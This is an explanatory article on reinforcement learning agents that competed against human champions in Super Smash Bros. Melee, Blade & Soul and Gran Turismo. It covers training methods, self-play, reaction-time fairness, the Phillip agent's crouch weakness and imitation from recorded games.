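# Reinforcement learning agents against human champions in fighting and driving video games

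## How an agent learns a competitive game, and what a win over a human measures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, plays a game repeatedly, and training makes the actions that led to a higher score more likely. Since 2017, several groups have used this method to build agents that beat top human players at fast video games. The main cases are Super Smash Bros. Melee, a Nintendo fighting game from 2001; Blade & Soul, an online role-playing game with one-against-one duels; and Gran Turismo, a driving simulation for the PlayStation. Machines have also beaten strong humans at chess and Go, and later at StarCraft II and Dota 2.

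What such a win measures depends on how the agent came by its skill and on the terms of the match.

### One decision, and what training does with it

A video game advances in small steps called frames. Super Smash Bros. Melee has a frame rate of 60 frames per second, so each frame lasts about 17 milliseconds. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) let their agent act on every second frame, or 30 times a second. They would have preferred fewer actions, to match human play better, but some characters can only make a short hop if the player releases the jump button within two frames of pressing it.

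At each step, the agent receives an observation, in this case a list of numbers from the game's memory that gives each player's position, velocity and current move, along with a few other values. Its policy, a neural network, turns those numbers into a probability for each of 54 possible actions (nine positions of the control stick, each with one of five buttons or none). The agent draws one action from those probabilities and sends it to the game. It then receives a reward of +1 for knocking the opponent out of bounds, −1 for being knocked out of bounds, and a small amount for damage dealt or taken. Meanwhile, a separate training program collects the observations, actions and rewards and uses them to adjust the network.

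The damage term is an example of reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards to guide learning towards the real goal. Knockouts are rare, and Firoiu and colleagues thought that learning from them alone would be very difficult. Shaping can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

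The agent's aim is a sum over the future. Write r₀ for the reward that follows the present decision, r₁ for the one after it, and so on. Training searches for the policy that maximises

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance and the opponent may do, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent has two options. A quick jab earns 0.1 at once and nothing in the next two steps, so it is worth 0.1. Stepping into range costs 0.1 in damage, earns nothing on the second step and brings a knockout worth 1 on the third:

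−0.1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 1) = 0.71

The agent should take the hit. If γ were 0.2, the same sequence would come to −0.06 and the jab would be better.

Designers choose the discount factor, which sets how far ahead an agent looks. Firoiu and colleagues chose a value at which a reward two seconds away counts half as much as one now. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) used 0.995 for Blade & Soul, and *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) used 0.9896. Both agents made ten decisions a second, so a reward counts half as much when it is about 14 seconds away in Blade & Soul and 6.6 seconds away in Gran Turismo. At the start of a two-minute duel or lap, a reward at the end counts for almost nothing.

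### The policy, the critic and the supply of experience

A knockout may follow a hundred decisions, and the reward carries no label for the ones that helped. Most of the agents in these games therefore train a second network alongside the policy. This is the critic, which estimates how much discounted reward will follow from a given situation or action. Say the critic's estimate was 0.5 and the agent went on to collect 0.71. Its actions did 0.21 better than expected, and training raises their probability. Had it collected 0.3, training would have lowered it. In symbols, the change to the policy's weights is

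Δθ = α (R − V) ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the reward collected, V the critic's estimate, α a small step size, and the last term the direction in which to move the weights θ so that action a becomes more likely in situation s. The subtraction matters because much of the reward in a fight depends on the position a player was already in. Firoiu and colleagues found that their critic accounted for about 90% of the variation in reward, which left a much cleaner signal about the choice itself.

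A policy that settles early on one action per situation stops trying the others, so it never collects the evidence that one of them was better. To counter this, Firoiu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pushes the policy towards randomness. They had to tune the term's size by hand so that the agent would neither settle too early nor keep acting almost at random.

Algorithms also differ in which experience they can use. An on-policy algorithm learns only from play that the current policy has just produced, while an off-policy algorithm can also learn from older play stored in a replay buffer. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), on-policy training is usually more stable, but off-policy training gets more out of each piece of data. The Melee agent was close to on-policy and learned from a short queue of its most recent games.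 The Blade & Soul and Gran Turismo agents were off-policy, and the Gran Turismo buffer had room for ten million entries. Reusing old data suits Gran Turismo because the game runs on a console and cannot go faster than real time.

### When the opponent is learning too

The simplest opponent to train against is the scripted one that comes with the game. Firoiu and colleagues did this first, and their agents learned to beat Melee's built-in opponent at its highest difficulty. By their own account, those agents would not have troubled even a low-level tournament player, because the script follows one narrow strategy that is nothing like how experienced humans play.

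Self-play is the usual way to train an agent without a large supply of skilled human opponents. The agent plays against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme in which designers keep a population of policies, train a policy against opponents drawn from it, and add the result to the population.

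But self-play changes the mathematical problem. Oh and colleagues show why. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from situation s to s′ when the agent chooses a and the opponent b, and let q(b | s) be the opponent's policy. If q never changes, one can average the opponent away:

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ q(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over b

A fixed opponent can be treated as part of the game's physics, which leaves a one-player game that any one-player method works on. If the opponent is learning, q changes and P′ changes with it, so the agent's earlier experience comes from a different game. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, call this a moving target and note that most results about single learners no longer hold once two of them share an environment. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives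 the technical reason, which is that most of the algorithms are guaranteed to converge only in a stationary environment.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how self-play can fail. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, paper wins 0.25 points a round on average, rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.25. A learner therefore drifts to paper. Its opponent then learns scissors, the learner switches to rock, and the cycle can continue indefinitely without either player improving. The only stable pair of policies is for both sides to choose each option a third of the time, because neither can then gain by changing. Training against a pool of old copies as well as the newest one slows the cycling, because a policy that beats the newest copy must also do well against the older ones.

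Game theorists measure a policy's exploitability by how much the best possible counter-strategy would win against it. Beating a champion shows only that the champion did not find that counter-strategy during the match, so it puts no upper limit on the policy's exploitability.

### Why fighting and driving games

Both kinds of game suit trial and error. Each attempt is short. A Blade & Soul duel ends within three minutes, and a fast lap of Gran Turismo's Lago Maggiore track takes under two. Each attempt also produces a clear result, such as a knockout, remaining health or a lap time to the thousandth of a second. Software can run many copies of the game at once.

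Running many copies of the game at once matters more than running each copy fast, because these games run slowly compared with old Atari games, which researchers can run at over a hundred times real time. Firoiu and colleagues got Melee to about five times real time on a good modern processor and one to two times on a typical server, so they ran fifty or more copies in parallel. Oh and colleagues used a hundred simulators for each of three agents, and two weeks of training came to four years of play. Wurman and colleagues had consoles that ran only in real time, but the agent could drive up to twenty cars on each, so ten consoles could give 200 hours of driving every hour.

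Fighting games pose a different problem from driving games because both players commit to a move before either has seen the other's. Oh and colleagues describe a Blade & Soul duel as a series of rock-paper-scissors games. For example, if one player tries to stun an opponent who is using a skill that resists stuns, the opponent gains the advantage. By their rough estimate, the agent chooses from 144 combinations of skill, movement and facing ten times a second. An agent that always responded to the same situation in the same way would be easy to predict, and they chose their algorithm partly because it learns a policy with some randomness.

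Driving alone involves no guessing of that sort. The Gran Turismo agent sets two continuous quantities, one for steering and one that runs from full brake to full throttle. A fast driver works at the limit of the tyres' grip, where a small error in either can send the car wide or out of control. In a time trial, the car races the clock alone, so there is no opponent whose behaviour changes as it learns. Racing against other cars brings back that problem, but unlike chess and rock-paper-scissors, racing is not zero-sum, meaning that one side's mistake is not always the other side's gain. Wurman and colleagues point out that a human who brakes a fraction early may be hit from behind by a car whose driver then takes the penalty. An agent that had raced only against copies of itself would never have met such a driver, so they added slower and clumsier opponents to the training.

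### Five questions to put to a claimed win

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) reviewed well-known matches between humans and machines and listed the ways the two sides can differ: what they perceive, how they act, how much they have practised, what they have read, how much computing they do, whether they get nervous, and what they know about the world outside the game. They conclude that a completely fair match would need a machine essentially equivalent to a human. Wurman and colleagues concede this and say that they aimed for "fair enough". That seems the right standard, but each match has to be checked against it. The five main questions are what the agent observed, how fast it could react, what the organisers held fixed, how many games it played and against whom, and whether the humans could practise against it.

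An agent can read the screen, as a person does, or take exact values from the game's memory, as the Melee agent did. Firoiu and colleagues argue that a version working from pixels would have performed about as well, which is plausible given how well networks handle images, but they did not build one. The Gran Turismo agent received the load on each tyre and the precise position and speed of nearby cars, including those behind it, which a human can see only by using a mirror or looking back. In other respects it had less information than a human, because it represented each rival car as a single point and could detect the kerbs beyond the track's edge only by driving on them. Canaan and colleagues observe that working from pixels would not make the comparison equal either, since software can judge from an image whether a target is in range far more accurately than a human eye can.

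Reaction time matters most in fighting games, where a fast enough player can wait for the opponent's move and then respond to it. The Gran Turismo agent needed 23 to 30 milliseconds to receive an observation and respond, while a commonly quoted figure for professional athletes is 200 to 250 milliseconds. Oh and colleagues gave their fighting-game agent a delay between decision and effect that averaged 230 milliseconds. Agents and humans also differ in how often they can act. The Gran Turismo agent made ten decisions a second, while a human with a steering wheel and pedals has control at 60 updates a second and can turn the wheel smoothly.

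The organisers also held much of each game constant. The 2017 Melee agent played one of the game's 26 characters, against the same character, on one stage. Oh and colleagues had both sides play the same class, out of 11 in Blade & Soul, with identical skills. Wurman and colleagues raced on three pairings of car and track. There are good reasons for such limits (the Blade & Soul classes are not equally strong, for example), but they narrow what a win shows. A person who beats a Go champion could presumably also play decently on a board of another size. Canaan and colleagues warn that observers assume a program has the same breadth, when it usually has none.

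Reported wins often come from only a few games. Against S2J, the highest-ranked of its listed opponents, the Melee agent scored four knockouts and conceded two. The first player to score four knockouts wins a tournament game, so this is about one game's worth of evidence. The most aggressive of the Blade & Soul agents won its two games on stage at the 2018 world championship event. An agent evenly matched with its opponents would win both games one time in four. Including the private tests beforehand, the same agent won 11 of 12 games. If the games were independent, an evenly matched agent would do at least that well about once in 315 tries. This is much stronger evidence, although it comes from only a handful of people. Time trials provide stronger evidence still, because lap times can be compared across many more players. Wurman and colleagues compared a hundred of their agent's laps on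 one track with the best laps of more than 17,700 players.

Practice, the last question, gets the least attention and may be the most important. A champion usually faces the agent without having practised against it, after it has trained on years' worth of games. In the Gran Turismo time trials, the humans could at least see a "ghost" of the agent's car as they drove. Valerio Gallo lost on the Maggiore track with a lap of 114.466 seconds against the agent's 114.249, but later improved to 114.181. Agents can also improve between matches. Wurman and colleagues' agent lost its first team race against human drivers in July 2021, and its developers studied the defeat and retrained it before it won in October. The fullest test of human practice comes from Dota 2. After OpenAI's agent beat the world champion team in April 2019, OpenAI opened it to players around the world for four days, Canaan and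 colleagues report. The agent won 99.4% of its competitive games, but one team of humans beat it ten times in a row.

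## Super Smash Bros. Melee, 2017: an agent that beat ten ranked players and fell to a crouch

The Melee agent, nicknamed Phillip, began as a student project. In January 2017, Vlad Firoiu, an MIT student who played in Melee tournaments, took it to Genesis 4, a large tournament in San Jose. According to Quartz, professionals gathered around a four-year-old laptop, away from the main stage, to play against it. The agent came out ahead of all ten ranked players in the published results, but one professional found that crouching near the edge of the stage made it kill itself.

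In Melee, each hit raises a character's damage percentage instead of draining a health bar, and the higher the percentage, the further the next hit throws the character. A player loses a life when their character flies out of bounds or falls off the stage and cannot get back, and loses the game after losing four lives. Even a character that has not been hit can die by walking off the edge.

### What the agent received and what earned it reward

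Firoiu and colleagues took the agent's inputs from the game's memory, and MIT CSAIL's own announcement, *AI beats pros at Super Smash Bros*, likewise describes a network that received coordinates. Some later accounts get this wrong, including *Training Super Smash Bros. Melee Agents* (Lee, Hu and Do, 2025), which says the agent learned from raw screen pixels.

Phillip received the opponent's exact position and an exact code for what the opponent's character was doing. This code can take over three hundred values, which distinguish jumping, running, crouching, rolling and each kind of attack, according to *At Human Speed* (2018), in which Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum gave a later agent human-like reactions. An agent that works from pixels may fail because it misreads the picture, but Phillip failed against a crouching player despite having this information.

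The agent's observations left out projectiles, such as the lasers that some characters fire. This is one reason the agent played Captain Falcon, who has none.

The network that chose one of the 54 actions thirty times a second was small, with two hidden layers of 128 units each. It had no memory, so it based each decision only on the current situation. Firoiu and colleagues also tried recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, but could not train a competent one.

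Damage counted for little in the reward next to a knockout, which was worth 1. The *project nabla writeup* (2022), a technical note on a later Melee agent with the same reward, gives the weight on damage as 0.01 per percentage point. Dealing 100 points of damage was therefore worth as much as a knockout. The discount factor follows from the two-second half-life, which is 60 decisions:

γ⁶⁰ = 0.5, so γ = 0.5^(1/60) ≈ 0.9885

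At that rate, a knockout five seconds away is worth 18% as much as an immediate one, and a knockout ten seconds away is worth 3% as much. The agent therefore had a strong incentive to win the current exchange and almost none to plan beyond it.

### Two ways to beat the built-in opponent

Firoiu and colleagues first trained two kinds of agent against the game's built-in opponent. One was an actor-critic, which has a policy and a critic. The other used Q-learning, which has no separate policy. A Q-learning network estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action a in situation s, written Q(s, a). Training moves each estimate towards

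r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. To play, the agent favours the actions with the highest estimates, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours them.

Both agents beat the built-in opponent. The actor-critic learned to attack and counter-attack much like a human player, while the Q-learner learned to lure the opponent into killing itself. The Q-learner moved to the edge of the stage and let the opponent start a sequence of two attacks. The first attack hit, but the second missed and carried the opponent off the stage.

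This trick pays well under the reward. Suppose the first attack does 10 points of damage and the opponent dies one second (30 decisions) later:

−0.10 + 0.9885³⁰ × 1 ≈ −0.10 + 0.71 = 0.61

The agent accepts a small immediate loss for a larger gain later, which requires good positioning and timing. But the trick works only on an opponent that keeps making the same fatal mistake. A human who fell off the stage that way once or twice would learn to avoid it.

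The actor-critic's fighting looks more useful against people, but it was no match for competitive players either. The built-in opponent follows a narrow, mostly deterministic script, so an agent can do well by learning its habits. The opponent also fails to punish many of the agent's own bad habits, so training does not remove them.

Parr, Dilipkumar and Liu (2017) ran into the same problem in *Nintendo Super Smash Bros. Melee* with an agent that only had to avoid being hit. They gave it five evasive actions and a reward for every frame in which it stood still with no damage. After a month's worth of matches, their best version could dodge the toughest built-in opponent for a full minute 74.6% of the time. They say it "overfits" that opponent's strategy, even though they spread 30% of the training over the easier difficulty levels. The 74.6% therefore measures how well the agent dodged one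 scripted opponent and gives little idea of how long it would last against a person.

### What two weeks of self-play changed

Firoiu responded by making the agent play against older copies of itself. Only the actor-critic learned well this way. The Q-learners did badly whenever their opponent was also learning, though they did reasonably well against fixed networks. Firoiu and colleagues attributed this to the changing opponent. Q(s, a) estimates the future reward from an action, which depends on the opponent's replies, so the estimate goes out of date each time the opponent changes. The results of Parr and colleagues fit this explanation, since their Q-learning agents did well against a fixed script. Their actor-critic got stuck standing still and collecting reward until the first hit, but they spent little time tuning it, so their comparison of the two methods is weak.

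Quartz reports that Firoiu left the self-play running, forgot about it for a week, and found that he could not beat the resulting agent. By Genesis 4 the agent had trained for two weeks. If fifty copies of the game ran throughout at one to two times real time, it had played the equivalent of about two to four years without a break. Gravy, one of the professionals who lost to it, had played Captain Falcon professionally for nearly five years, but only for part of each day.

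By playing against copies of itself, which fight far more competently than the script, the agent learned techniques that nobody had programmed. One was "dash dancing", darting back and forth so that the opponent cannot tell when it will attack. It also followed opponents over the edge and stomped on them as they tried to return, where most humans would stay safely on the stage and let them fall. In MIT CSAIL's announcement, Firoiu describes the agent as sometimes very conservative, waiting for an opening, and at other times taking risks off the stage for a quick kill.

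It also had habits that looked like mistakes to professionals, such as often using the forward smash, a slow and powerful attack that tournament players avoid because it leaves them open for too long. The *project nabla writeup* describes an agent that also overused smash attacks, and suggests that it did so because it could exploit its fast reactions and had not learned to punish missed attacks as professionals do. If Phillip had not learned to punish them either, self-play could not have corrected the habit, because its opponent was a copy with the same weakness.

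### The results against ten professionals

Firoiu and colleagues tested the agent against ten professionals, with both sides playing Captain Falcon on the Battlefield stage. The table gives the results. The players' ranks and usual characters come from SmashWiki's *SSBMRank 2016*, a list of the world's top 100 players drawn up by a panel of over fifty professionals, organisers and volunteers.

| Player | World rank, 2016 | Usual characters | Agent's kills | Agent's deaths |
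|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2J | 16 | Captain Falcon | 4 | 2 |
| Zhu | 31 | Falco | 4 | 1 |
| Gravy | 41 | Captain Falcon | 8 | 5 |
| Crush | 49 | Fox | 3 | 2 |
| Mafia | 50 | Peach | 4 | 3 |
| Slox | 51 | Fox, Sheik | 6 | 4 |
| Redd | 59 | Fox, Marth | 12 | 8 |
| Darkrain | not on this list | – | 12 | 5 |
| Captain Smuckers | 64 | Captain Falcon | 8 | 5 |
| Kage | 70 | Ganondorf, Fox, Captain Falcon | 4 | 1 |
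| Total | | | 65 | 36 |

The agent won 65 of 101 knockouts, or 64%. If the two sides had been evenly matched and each knockout independent, the agent would have done at least this well about once in 400 tries. It was therefore probably better than these players as a group under these conditions.

The conditions were narrow, though, and the paper's title overstates its results by claiming a win over the world's best. Nobody from the top 15 played. The players' ranks also reflect their skill with characters of their choice, which were not always Captain Falcon. Quartz says that most of the ten mainly played him, but SmashWiki lists him for only four of the nine who appear in its ranking. Zhu was ranked 31st in the world as a Falco player. This mismatch may have mattered little, because the agent took knockouts at about the same rate against the four listed Captain Falcon players (24 of 37)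 as against the five others (29 of 47).

None of them played a full tournament set, which is the best of three or five games. Suppose the agent wins each knockout with probability p = 0.64, and write q = 1 − p for the chance that it loses one. Its chance of being first to four is

p⁴ (1 + 4q + 10q² + 20q³) ≈ 0.78

If the agent's chance of winning stayed at 78% in every game, it would have about an 88% chance of winning a best-of-three set, and longer matches would make it look even stronger. But a set also gives the human time to learn. Firoiu and colleagues noticed that many of their agents played very repetitively, even when their policies looked quite random on average. On most frames the choice of action makes no difference, because a character cannot break off an attack once it has begun. The randomness was mostly in those frames, so the agents could be predictable when their choices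 mattered. A professional with a few hours to practise might have exploited this.

The agent's largest advantage was its reaction time of 33 milliseconds, compared with over 200 for humans. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University who was not involved, told a reporter that the result did not shock him, because fighting games depend very little on long-term planning and very much on quick reactions. Firoiu and colleagues had anticipated this objection and chose Captain Falcon partly because many of his attacks take about 15 frames, or 250 milliseconds, to become active, which makes it hard for him to punish an opening the instant it appears.

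In a match between two Captain Falcons, however, the human's attacks are just as slow as the agent's. An agent that detects an attack after 33 milliseconds has over 200 left to block, dodge or step away, while a human who takes 200 milliseconds to notice one has about 50. So the choice of character weakened the agent's offence but may well have helped its defence. When Firoiu and colleagues delayed the agent's actions by six to ten frames, still less than a human's reaction time, its performance dropped sharply.

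### Why a crouching opponent beat it

A player could beat the agent just by crouching near one edge of the stage and waiting. The agent would not attack, and eventually it went off the other side and died. Parr and colleagues, who built on Firoiu's code later in 2017, mention this as a known weakness.

Firoiu and colleagues hypothesize that training lacked variety. The network had only played old copies of itself, and none of them had crouched at the edge and waited. In The Next Web's *Super Smash Bros AI beats top humans before 'failing spectacularly'* (2017), Firoiu said more generally that an AI facing something new "can fail remarkably and spectacularly". According to Digital Trends, he also saw the flaw as a warning about using agents trained in simulation in the real world.

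The hypothesis makes sense because training adjusts the network's weights using only the situations that arise in its training games. In any other situation, the network still produces probabilities for all 54 actions, but its weights weren't fitted to that situation. The resulting actions may be sensible, or they may take the character off the stage.

Crouching won knockouts with no drawback, so self-play should have rewarded any copy that tried it. None discovered it, probably because random exploration almost never produces a long crouch, whereas a human can decide to try one. Firoiu said that the opponent had to crouch for a long period. If that means five seconds, a copy would have to hold the stick down for 150 decisions in a row. Even a copy that chose to hold it down nine times out of ten would manage this about once in seven million attempts. If it did succeed, the discount would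 cut the value of the knockout to 0.18 at the moment the crouch began.

The network's lack of memory might also have contributed. A person in a standoff notices after a few seconds that nothing is happening and tries something else. Phillip had no record of the previous ten seconds, so while the situation stayed the same, it kept choosing among its actions with the same probabilities.

### The repair with six characters

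Firoiu and colleagues then trained six networks, one for each of the six most popular tournament characters (Fox, Falco, Sheik, Marth, Peach and Captain Falcon), by having them play each other for several days. Firoiu found the networks challenging to play against, and they did not show the earlier agent's strange behaviour. The researchers suspect that the variety of opponents was the reason. They then used the six as fixed opponents for training new networks, none of which found a "degenerate" way to beat them, meaning a trick like the crouch, so the researchers "tentatively declare that weakness resolved".

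The repair gives some support to their explanation that too little variety caused the weakness, because adding variety apparently removed it. It is also evidence against lack of memory being the whole cause, if the six networks had no memory either.

But the experiment changed two things at once: the networks' opponents and, for five of the six, the character they played. A cleaner test would have been to train six Captain Falcon networks separately, have them play each other, and check whether the crouch still worked. That would have shown whether the networks needed to face different characters or just other networks. All six networks also earned reward by fighting, so even with different characters, none had much reason to try doing nothing for ten seconds.

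The failure of new networks to find a trick is weaker evidence than it looks, and Firoiu and colleagues had established their conclusion only "tentatively". The new networks searched by the same trial and error as the original agent and its copies, which had played for two weeks without finding the crouch, so they could have missed other weaknesses too. It would have been more convincing to invite the professional who discovered the crouch to play the six networks for an afternoon, or to train opponents specifically to defeat one of them, as researchers later did with other agents.

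Recorded human games are another source of variety. The successor program, which vladfi1 describes in *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, starts by imitating them and so plays much more like a person.

### How much carried over to another character

Phillip performed much worse when Firoiu and colleagues changed the characters or the stage, so they measured how much training on one character helped a network learn another. They started each network either from scratch or from one that already played a different character, and counted the hours until it broke even (an average reward of zero) against the six benchmark networks. Each row below is the character being learned, with the quickest to learn from scratch at the top, and each column is the starting point.

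| Learning to play | Peach | Fox | Falco | Sheik | Marth | Captain Falcon | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 26 |
| Fox | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 31 |
| Falco | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 35 |
| Sheik | 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Marth | 7 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Captain Falcon | 10 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 0 | 53 |

A network trained to play Fox learned Falco in 2 hours, compared with 35 hours from scratch. This was the easiest case because the two characters are near copies. The longest transfer in the table, from Fox to Captain Falcon, took 13 hours, about a quarter of the 53 hours needed from scratch. No transfer took more than 28% of the time needed to learn the same character from scratch.

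Firoiu and colleagues think the saving comes from tactics that every character needs, such as staying on the stage, attacking in the opponent's direction, and dodging or shielding against attacks. That is plausible, but part of the saving may have come from familiarity with the opponents. The zeros on the diagonal suggest that the starting networks were the benchmark networks themselves, or at least equally good. If so, they had already spent days playing the opponents used in the test. A test against new opponents would have separated the two explanations.

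When trained from scratch, agents learned Peach fastest, in 26 hours, although tournament players rate her fifth of the six characters. Her attacks are fast and powerful, so an agent can earn reward with them almost immediately. Captain Falcon and Marth took the longest. They depend more on movement, which earns reward only when a later attack lands.

Each of these transfers produced a new network for a new character. Firoiu and colleagues had little success training a single network to play several characters. The network did not adapt its strategy to the character it was playing, and fell back on the fairly small set of moves that are good for all of them. The researchers compare this to networks that learn to reproduce images and end up drawing a blurry average. A human professional can switch from Fox to Captain Falcon between games and play both well, and several players in the results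 table had to make such a switch to face the agent.

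## Melee at human reaction speed: how much of the win was reflexes

The 2017 agent reacted in 33 milliseconds, several times faster than any person, so its wins over ten professionals may be due more to speed than to skill. A fast enough program can win at Melee without learning anything. Petro wrote one by hand in 2017 that, according to Firoiu and colleagues in *At Human Speed*, plays almost perfectly against humans in a limited setting where it can make full use of its reactions. They slowed their own agent to roughly human speed and tested it against a professional, who won most of the games.

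An average person takes about 250 milliseconds, or 15 frames of Melee, to react to something they see. Firoiu and colleagues consider 12 frames (200 milliseconds) the fastest plausible time for a human. People react somewhat faster to sounds, and professionals sometimes listen for a cue instead of watching for one.

### What a delay does to an agent

Firoiu and colleagues delayed the agent's actions by putting a queue between the agent and the game. At each step, the agent's new action goes to the back of the queue and the game carries out the action at the front. If the queue holds d actions, each action takes effect d steps late. The agent's input includes the queued actions, so it can take them into account when it chooses the next one.

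But the agent must choose each action before it can observe the situation in which that action will take effect. For example, the shoulder button raises a shield on the ground but makes the character dodge in the air. If the agent chooses to block, but an earlier action in the queue makes the character jump first, the character dodges instead. Small errors in position also matter, because they can determine whether an attack hits or misses.

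The delay also makes the learning problem much larger. Without it, the current state of the game is enough to act on. With it, the agent must also take account of everything in the queue. If there are |A| possible actions, the queue can hold |A|ᵈ different sequences, and the number of distinct situations grows by that factor. For the 2017 agent's 54 actions and a queue of six, the factor is

54⁶ ≈ 25 billion

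A neural network can generalise from similar situations, so it does not need to encounter every one of these situations in training. But to choose well, it must predict where the queued actions will lead, and the reward trains that prediction only indirectly.

Firoiu and colleagues measured the effect of reaction delay by training agents for a day against Melee's built-in opponent, with delays of up to 250 milliseconds in 50-millisecond steps. Longer delays slowed learning and lowered the final reward. The difficulty is not limited to fighting games. When they trained agents on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds, scores fell clearly on five, and the results on Ms. Pac-Man were mixed.

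### Predicting the moment when the action lands

People cope with slow reactions by anticipating. In an optical illusion called the flash-lag effect, a moving object appears ahead of where it really is, which suggests that the brain shows a prediction of the present. Firoiu and colleagues gave their agent something similar, a neural network that predicts the next state of the game from the current state and an action. Call this model P, the current state s, and the queued actions q₁ to q₆, in the order in which the game will carry them out. The agent runs the model once for each:

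ŝ₁ = P(s, q₁), ŝ₂ = P(ŝ₁, q₂), and so on up to ŝ₆ = P(ŝ₅, q₆)

The policy then chooses an action for the predicted state ŝ₆, an estimate of the game's state when that action takes effect. If the predictions were perfect, the task would be the same as playing with no delay.

Inside the model, each part of the next state is a blend of two guesses:

P(s, a) = F × (s + D) + (1 − F) × N

Here D is a predicted change to the old value, N is a completely new value, and F is a weight between 0 and 1. Separate networks produce all three. D suits quantities such as position and velocity, which usually change little from one step to the next, while N lets the model handle abrupt changes.

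Training compares each predicted state with the state the game reached. It also has to start counting an action's rewards only when the game carries it out, because anything that happens while the action is queued results from earlier choices.

Firoiu and colleagues gave the critic the true state from six steps later instead of a prediction. They could do this because the critic is used only during training, when the recording already contains that state. The true state makes the critic's estimate more accurate. It also doesn't give the new action undeserved credit, because an action still in the queue cannot have influenced the state in which it will take effect.

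One weakness of the model is that its input includes the agent's queued actions but not the opponent's upcoming ones. It treats the opponent as part of the environment. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to dash left or right. Because training penalises squared errors in position, the best prediction is the midpoint, where the opponent will almost certainly not be. Firoiu and colleagues suggest a model that accounts for both players' actions, which would let an agent reason about what the opponent might choose.

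The first test used three agents with a four-step delay, about 217 milliseconds, that predicted zero, two or four steps ahead. Against the built-in opponent, the agents that predicted did slightly worse, partly because the model takes extra time to run and train. When the three agents trained against each other, the one that predicted all four steps won by a wide margin, and predicting only half the delay was not enough. As in 2017, the built-in opponent was too easy to exploit to be a useful test of skill.

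### The games against Professor Pro

The human test was a series of games against Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom, ranked 41st internationally. The agents he faced acted on every second frame. Each step of delay therefore lasts two frames, and the skipped frame adds another half a frame on average:

6 steps: 6 × 2 + 0.5 = 12.5 frames ≈ 208 milliseconds

7 steps: 7 × 2 + 0.5 = 14.5 frames ≈ 242 milliseconds

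These delays are on either side of the Blade & Soul agent's 230-millisecond average. Firoiu and colleagues report the following results from tournament-format games.

| Delay | Steps predicted | Days of training | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 ms | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 208 ms | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 242 ms | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The agent in the last row was the one in the second row after another week of training at the longer delay.

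The two versions of the predictive agent together won five of fifteen games against Professor Pro. Firoiu and colleagues describe the predictive agents as close to even with him, but fifteen games are too few to rule out a large gap. An agent equal to Professor Pro would win five or fewer about 15% of the time, and the score is consistent with any true win rate from roughly 12% to 62%. The games do show that an agent with human-like reactions could sometimes beat a strong professional.

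The results are weaker evidence on whether prediction helped. If it made no difference, there would still be about a 15% chance that none of the agent's five wins came in the six games played without it. The contest between the agents is better evidence for prediction. These calculations also treat the games as independent, which they probably were not, since a professional learns an opponent's habits during a session. One player's results also cannot show how the agent would have done against people with other styles.

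Judging by its share of knockouts, the 2017 agent had about a 78% chance of winning a game against its ten opponents. Of the agents that played with a delay, the two that used prediction won 33% of their games against Professor Pro, and the one that didn't won none. The drop suggests that speed mattered a great deal, but the training method, training time and human opponent also changed, so it doesn't measure the effect of speed alone. Isolating that effect would require training the same agent at several delays and testing each version against the same group of players.

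Even with the delay, the agent differed from a human player. It read exact values from the game's memory and took 1,800 actions a minute. Firoiu and colleagues note that top professionals rarely exceed 400 even in StarCraft, a game known for rapid input. With a delay of nine steps, or 308 milliseconds, the agent also had to run the model nine times per decision, which took too long for live play.

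### Learning from recorded human games

Later Melee agents had a resource that the first ones lacked, which was a large supply of recorded online games. In 2019 Jas Laferriere started Project Slippi, which lets people play Melee online and saves a recording of each game. Hamelink (2025) explains in *Transfer Learning on Character Matchups in Super Smash Bros. Melee* that these files contain frame-by-frame data from the game's memory, including the players' positions and actions. Researchers would otherwise have had to extract this data from video. In 2025 Firoiu published well over half a million recordings from the three highest ranks of online play.

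Each frame of a recording pairs a situation with what a skilled human did in it, which is what imitation learning needs. The network reads the recent state of the game and gives a probability to every possible controller input. Training then minimises

−log π(a | s)

where a is the input that the human really made. If the network had given that input a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. If it had given it 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and training makes a larger correction.

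Imitation gives an agent techniques it would be unlikely to find by trial and error, such as wavedashing, in which a player air-dodges into the ground to slide along it. An agent that presses buttons at random will rarely produce the right sequence, and even then it may earn no reward for it. An imitator learns the sequence because good players use it constantly. It also learns habits that have nothing to do with winning. Some Melee agents have picked up "hand warmers", the flashy movements that players perform to keep their fingers loose.

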